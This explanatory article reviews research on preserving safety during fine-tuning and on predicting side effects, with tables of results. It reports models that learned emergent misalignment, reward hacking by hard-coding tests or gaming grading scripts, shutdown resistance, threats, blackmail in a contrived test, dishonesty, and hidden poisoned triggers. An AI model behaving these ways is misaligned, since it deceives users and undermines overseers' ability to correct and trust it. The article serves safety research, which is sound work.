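An old copy of a model can restore old behaviour, but it can't teach the company's documents because it has never seen them. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using the same model as teacher and student, but giving the teacher extra information. The teacher gets a question with an example answer in its prompt, while the student gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

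Adding an example to the prompt makes the teacher much more accurate. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a tool-use test from 42% to 100%. The teacher also stays fairly close to the original model because it answers in its own words. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT.

To test learning of new facts, the team used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They generated questions and answers from the articles for SFT and self-distillation. The indirect test questions included which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

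| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The continued pretraining used the original articles, and would probably have worked better with many rewrites of them. Even so, self-distillation clearly beat SFT and worked almost as well as giving the model the correct article.

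In separate experiments, the team trained the model on science questions, tool use or medical reasoning and measured how much it forgot. Self-distillation improved the new skill without a significant drop across six general benchmarks, whereas SFT caused substantial forgetting. The team also tried Thinking Machines Lab's recovery step after SFT, but it restored only some of the lost ability. The company's own result was better, but the two aren't directly comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues used more benchmarks and picked each method's settings for the best score on the new task, which may have favoured settings that cause more forgetting.

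Self-distillation also suits reasoning models when the domain data contains only short answers. SFT on such medical data lowered Olmo 3's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning length.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters scored 4 and 7 points higher. The experiments didn't cover larger models or refusals.

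The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though it has been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues prevented this by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. This might also protect refusals, which depend heavily on those tokens, but that is speculation.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on data with a known flaw. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction asking for the flaw to the training prompts, then remove the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from ordinary fine-tuning. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, often still in capitals.

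The likely reason is that the instruction already makes Spanish answers probable, so training has little left to change. Let s be the model's score for answering in Spanish and p the resulting probability. In a simplified case with two choices, training on a Spanish answer raises s in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 2% to 98%, this factor falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still has to learn those from training.

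Tan and colleagues then trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow task, even when it was writing insecure code. An instruction of similar length that didn't describe the flaw had no such effect. This fits the result of the teaching control in the original insecure-code experiment.

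Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model can learn a useful skill from bad examples. They trained the Qwen2-7B base model on programs that passed the one test in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. They tried adding four different instructions to the training prompts. With two of them, including one that asked for code that worked only on that test, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had presumably learned format and syntax from these programs without learning to cheat.

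Small changes in the instruction's wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in a small Gemma model much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. Wichers and colleagues recommend testing several instructions on the untrained model and picking the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted behavior. In four of their five tests, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with its later benefit, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so the instructions couldn't be ranked. Adding such instructions to clean data didn't significantly harm performance on the trained tasks, although in one case it made the model worse at following instructions.

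A hospital whose training data includes many letters from the 1990s could try adding "You are a doctor writing in 1995" to the training prompts, so that the model doesn't apply outdated medicine in other contexts. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the method works only for flaws that someone has noticed and can describe.

The unwanted trait can also return. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misaligned answers in an inoculated model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found similar hidden triggers after inoculation and after diluting bad data with good data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the method during midtraining, with a new token in place of an ordinary phrase, but prompts containing that token still increased misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues,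 Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in RL for production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

### Restoring the refusal direction

If a hospital has already fine-tuned a model and finds that it refuses less, it may be able to repair the weights without more training. In November 2026, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, presented a method called SPECTRA. It uses the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

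1. Find the refusal direction, r, in the original chat model.
2. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record the output of selected weight matrices.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of this output. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of an output lying along them.
4. Replace each selected weight matrix W with W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW, where α sets the strength of the repair.

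If a matrix used to produce the output h, it now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r

The number in brackets tends to be large for harmful requests and small for harmless ones, so the repair mainly affects requests the model should refuse. The original model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's because it separated the two kinds of request more clearly.

The team tested five public models that other people had fine-tuned. The table shows the share of harmful in-domain requests that each model answered, and how many percentage points the repair changed its domain score and its rate of needless refusals.

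| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Change in domain scores | Change in needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 0 and 0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | +1.0 and −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 0 and 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | −1.3 | +1.3 |

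The repair also made most of the models harder to *jailbreak* (trick into answering with a specially written prompt). Four of the five models still refused at least 99 of 100 direct requests from a general safety test before the repair, so there was little to fix there. Gemma's finance model, which improved most, lost 5 points on a reading test.

Chhabra and colleagues measured needless refusals on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, few of which resemble harmful requests, so the figures are less reassuring than they look. A doctor's question about a lethal dose is a much harder case, and the method could plausibly treat it as harmful. They also tuned the strength and number of directions separately for each model, so a new user might get worse results. Both model families are old and small. Restoring refusals also wouldn't by itself correct dishonesty or other misalignment.

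### Carrying over safety from pretraining

Safety training late in development may be easy to disturb, so some researchers put it into pretraining. The developers of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained it on web text after rewriting risky documents as safer explanations, refusals or educational articles. The model remained nearly as safe after later fine-tuning on school maths. But pretraining is expensive, and SafeLM is a weak model, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

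In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to better models through on-policy distillation. The student model wrote continuations of SafeLM's safety texts, and SafeLM supplied the target probabilities. The student also trained on ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability. Llama students split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the team first matched groups of tokens that covered the same words.

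They then fine-tuned each student for one pass on GSM8K's maths problems. The table gives the average share of harmful requests answered on four tests, before and after this training.

| Student | Ordinary safety training | Distillation from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

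The students kept their general ability, with average scores close to or above those of models with ordinary safety training. For SmolLM2, the benefit required both SafeLM as the teacher and answers written by the student. Its rate after maths training was 15.5% when it learned from text written by SafeLM instead of its own answers, and 15.8% when the teacher had only ordinary safety training.

The benefit shrinks in students from another model family. It also disappears when enough of the fine-tuning data is harmful. When 10% of the fine-tuning examples were unsafe, the distilled SmolLM2 was still somewhat safer than the ordinary version, but at 20% the two were about equally unsafe.

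The comparison may overstate how much the method would help a hospital using a finished commercial model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training on school maths hardly affected the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had given far more extensive safety training than the student models in this comparison received. Shang and colleagues also measured safety after a single pass, when it may be near its lowest. They report the student models' general ability only before the maths training, so it is unknown whether the method reduces domain performance.

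### How the methods compare

The table lists the main results for each method. The last column gives the largest model in the cited experiments and, where the source states it, the size of the training data. Most results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and several teams never tested refusals.

| Method | Domain gain | Safety or earlier behaviour kept | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
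| Adding safety examples | Not tested on a domain; general scores stayed level | Far fewer harmful answers, but many needless refusals with 2,000 examples | 13 billion parameters; 22,000 examples |
| Mixing in the model's own chat answers | Company knowledge 18% → 36%, against 43% without mixing | IFEval 85% → 79%; refusals not tested | 8 billion parameters; data size not given |
| Mixing, then on-policy distillation | Company knowledge 18% → 41% | IFEval 85% → 83%; refusals not tested | 8 billion parameters; data size not given |
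| Self-distillation | 89% of new-fact questions fully correct, against 80% for SFT | Little loss on six general benchmarks; refusals not tested | 14 billion parameters for skills; 7 billion for facts, from 200,000 tokens of articles |
| Inoculation prompting | Narrow task mostly kept | Much less broad misalignment, but some prompts bring it back | GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed); 24,000 examples in a smaller model |
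| Restoring the refusal direction | Domain scores changed by −2.2 to +3.3 points | Fewer harmful domain requests answered in all five models | 9 billion parameters; no new training |
| Carrying over safety from pretraining | Not reported | 11.9% of harmful requests answered after maths training, against 16.7% | 8 billion parameters; about 7,500 maths problems |

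## Can side effects be predicted before a model is released?

Inoculation prompting works only on a flaw that someone can describe, and safety examples mainly protect the behaviour they illustrate. A developer therefore needs some idea of what might go wrong, but often has none. For example, seemingly harmless training in business skills contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. That dishonesty was discovered after the model's release, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

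A developer can look for trouble in the data before training, or in the trained model before release. Neither check is reliable yet.

### Guessing a side effect from the data

Ye and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released 6,575 small datasets. Training a model on any one of them changes its behaviour outside the dataset's subject. Each dataset has about 150 examples, and many look as natural as real assistant training data. The datasets produce eight behaviours, including encouraging drunk driving, resisting shutdown and talking like someone from the 19th century. One dataset opens with questions about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and school arithmetic, all with ordinary answers. After training on it, a small Qwen model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home".

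The team showed 64 of these datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did the same task.

| Who guessed | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
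| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing does so well in the middle column because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so a person who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 benefited too, because it usually answered "resisting shutdown" when it missed the intended behaviour. The last column better measures what GPT-5.6 can work out from the examples, and there it was still nearly three times as accurate as the researchers. Larger language models weren't always better at the task.

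It's hard to know how well these figures apply to a hospital's dataset. Much of the collection came from a search that favoured datasets whose effects AI judges failed to guess, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. But the guessers had a list of eight behaviours and knew that at least one applied, and a hospital would have no such list. In a test without the list, Claude Opus 4.8 named four possible side effects for each dataset. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. That is a respectable result, but a checker that always names four side effects will also raise many false alarms.

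The study can't give a false-alarm rate, because every dataset in it has a side effect. The rate matters a great deal if serious side effects are rare. Suppose 20 datasets in 1,000 have one, and a checker catches 86% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 17 bad datasets and 98 good ones, so 85% of its alarms will be false. (Apart from the 86%, these numbers are invented.)

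Prediction from the data also has limits, because many of the effects are weak. One dataset produced threats against the user in only 3 of 96 test answers, and some datasets didn't reproduce their effect when the team trained on them again. Still, 72% of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five of the other models the team tried, so the cause seems to lie largely in the data. That figure was 84% for datasets whose effect AI auditors had guessed and 53% for those whose effect none of the three auditors had guessed.

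### Clean data can make flawed data worse

These guesses each concern a single dataset, but developers usually train on a mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that flawed examples with little effect on their own can have a much larger effect when clean examples are added.

Their flawed examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade its work. Each came with an inoculation prompt stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. After training on 970 flawed examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the team replaced four-fifths of the flawed examples with clean ones, leaving 194, the rate rose to 15.7% under the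 inoculation prompt and was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The team used each run's worst point, so the rates are somewhat higher than they would typically be.

Harmless traits produced larger effects. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users made the student answer Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. In a similar experiment with archaic bird names, adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the share of 19th-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%.

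Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression. Two features of a flawed example could account for its trait: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let t be the weight the model puts on the task and g the weight it puts on the trigger. If the clean examples closely match the flawed ones, training looks for the t and g that minimise

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (n_c + a)t² + cg²

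Here n_p is the number of flawed examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first part shrinks as t and g together account for the trait. The second part penalises weight on the task, because clean examples have the same task without the trait. The constants a and c are the cost of moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, since the task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name. An ordinary chat message from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the share of the trait that appears there is g. Solving for it gives

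g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With 5,000 flawed examples and the values the team chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), g changes like this:

| Clean examples of the same kind | Share of the trait shown to Michael |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

Without clean data, the simplest solution is for the model to associate German with number lists. Hardly anyone asks for number lists in a normal chat, so the trait goes unnoticed. The clean lists rule out that association, leaving the name as the only explanation.

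In this regression model, unrelated clean data has no effect because it contains no examples of the task. The experimental results mostly fit this. With school maths problems as the clean data, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 6.0%, about the same as with no clean data. With Alpaca's general instructions it was 9.7%, which suggests that clean data can have an effect even if it only loosely resembles the task. The regression is only a sketch, and it can't explain why a small Gemma model learned to answer in German from 50,000 flawed lists and no clean ones.

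An auditor who tested the flawed lists and the clean lists separately would approve both. Only a test of the whole mixture, using prompts that included the name Michael, could reveal the problem. Hospital data could easily contain a similar trigger. Suppose one clinic's letters carry their own header and recommend outdated treatments, while the other clinics' letters have the same format and are up to date. The model might learn to give outdated advice whenever it sees that header. Nobody seems to have tested a case like this. Removing headers and other marks of origin before mixing the data might help. Clarke and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

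Diluting the training data doesn't usually make side effects worse. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which subliminal learning nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Their own language-model experiments used two small models and data built for the purpose.

### Screening and tracing training examples

Reading examples one by one, or having a language model do it, catches openly bad data. To find subtler problems, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed *persona vectors* in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. Like Nadaf's reckless-speaker directions, it comes from comparing the model's activity under opposite instructions. A developer can then score a training example with prompt x and answer y:

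score = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v

Here v is the persona vector, y′ is the answer the model would have written itself, and h is the average activity over an answer. A high score means the example pulls the model further towards the trait than its own answer would. Datasets with higher average scores tended to produce models that showed more of the trait. The score could pick up examples that look harmless to a reader. However, the developer has to choose the traits in advance, and few people would think to check cooking questions for drunk driving.

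*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Even when a developer knows which behaviour to remove, deleting the training examples that show it may not work. An informal study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL. SFT data is therefore an obvious place to filter, but Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering it often works surprisingly poorly. They studied three odd behaviours in a Gemini model trained only with SFT: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from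 the teacher model that had written the training answers, while the negative emotion depended less on the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. One possible reason is that the replacement answers taught the model something different, whereas deletion left it with the same teacher's answers to all the remaining prompts. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data produce the behaviours.

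*Influence functions* work in the other direction, from a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. They estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example, z, counted slightly more:

change in behaviour ≈ −ε g · H⁻¹∇L(z)

In this formula, g is the gradient of the behaviour's score, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, ε is the extra weight on it, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Without H, the formula would give the same gradient overlap as the kernel view of fine-tuning. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 8 billion rows and columns, so any practical method has to approximate it. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function*, uses this approach to find poisoned examples in instruction data, and notes that the computation required has traditionally prevented its use on large models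 and datasets.

Attribution can begin only after testing reveals a behaviour to trace, so it is more useful for fixing side effects than for predicting them. It may also identify examples that have nothing wrong with them. In the German experiment, deleting either the clean lists or the flawed ones would have stopped the German answers.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A more direct check is to give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and compare their answers. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, describe an invented medical model that recommends emergency help in 90% of urgent cases before an update and 20% after it. That counts as a shift because the drop exceeds a threshold of 10 percentage points, chosen beforehand. They also recommend a placebo control, a comparison that separates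 the effect of the update from the drift that any further training causes. This is useful because refusal scores can vary a lot between two runs on the same data.

Ciaperoni and colleagues want audits to measure a shift and also explain why it happened, partly for legal reasons. They say the EU's AI Act calls for a new assessment when a change alters a system's risk profile, and for evidence about causes after a serious incident.

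Comparing answers works well for detecting large changes in behaviour that someone thought to test for, but it can miss rare ones. If a side effect appears in 1% of answers, a test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Comparing the models' internal activity can give clues without the right prompts. *Activation Difference Lens* is a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025):

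1. Run both models on 10,000 random pieces of pretraining text and record their activity at a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result at each position.
3. Convert this difference into the words it most resembles.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers unrelated questions, and see what it writes.

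For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For one that had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty". The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

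These traces would be useful to a hospital that downloads a medical model without its training data. They would be less useful for a model the hospital trained itself, because they mostly reveal the subject of the data, which the hospital already knows. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting to examples that all share a theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, and developers often do this anyway to limit forgetting, so a model without a visible trace could still have side effects.

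### Asking the model what changed

The easiest check would be to ask the fine-tuned model how it has changed. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They tested each model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, then asked it whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in each category.

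They also trained *introspection adapters*, small add-on modules that learn from many fine-tuned models to describe such changes. Their own version, DAIA, takes the change that fine-tuning made to the model's internal activity as a separate input. For comparison, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the same activity. The table shows how often each method got the direction right for fine-tuned models it hadn't trained on.

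| Method | Qwen3 14B, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
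| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

Models without an adapter did worse than random guessing. Their scores are about what they would get by giving nearly the same answer every time, however training had changed them. The adapters improved the scores and made the models' written descriptions of their changes much better. But in new categories, where a warning would be most valuable, DAIA beat always giving the same answer by 8 points on Qwen and by only 1 point on Gemma. These differences are rough because only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set. Accuracy also doesn't separate false alarms from missed problems.

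Yoshida and colleagues had to measure the safety of well over a hundred fine-tuned models before they could train the adapters. A hospital with one model to check could instead give it the same 1,523 requests and see how its answers had changed.
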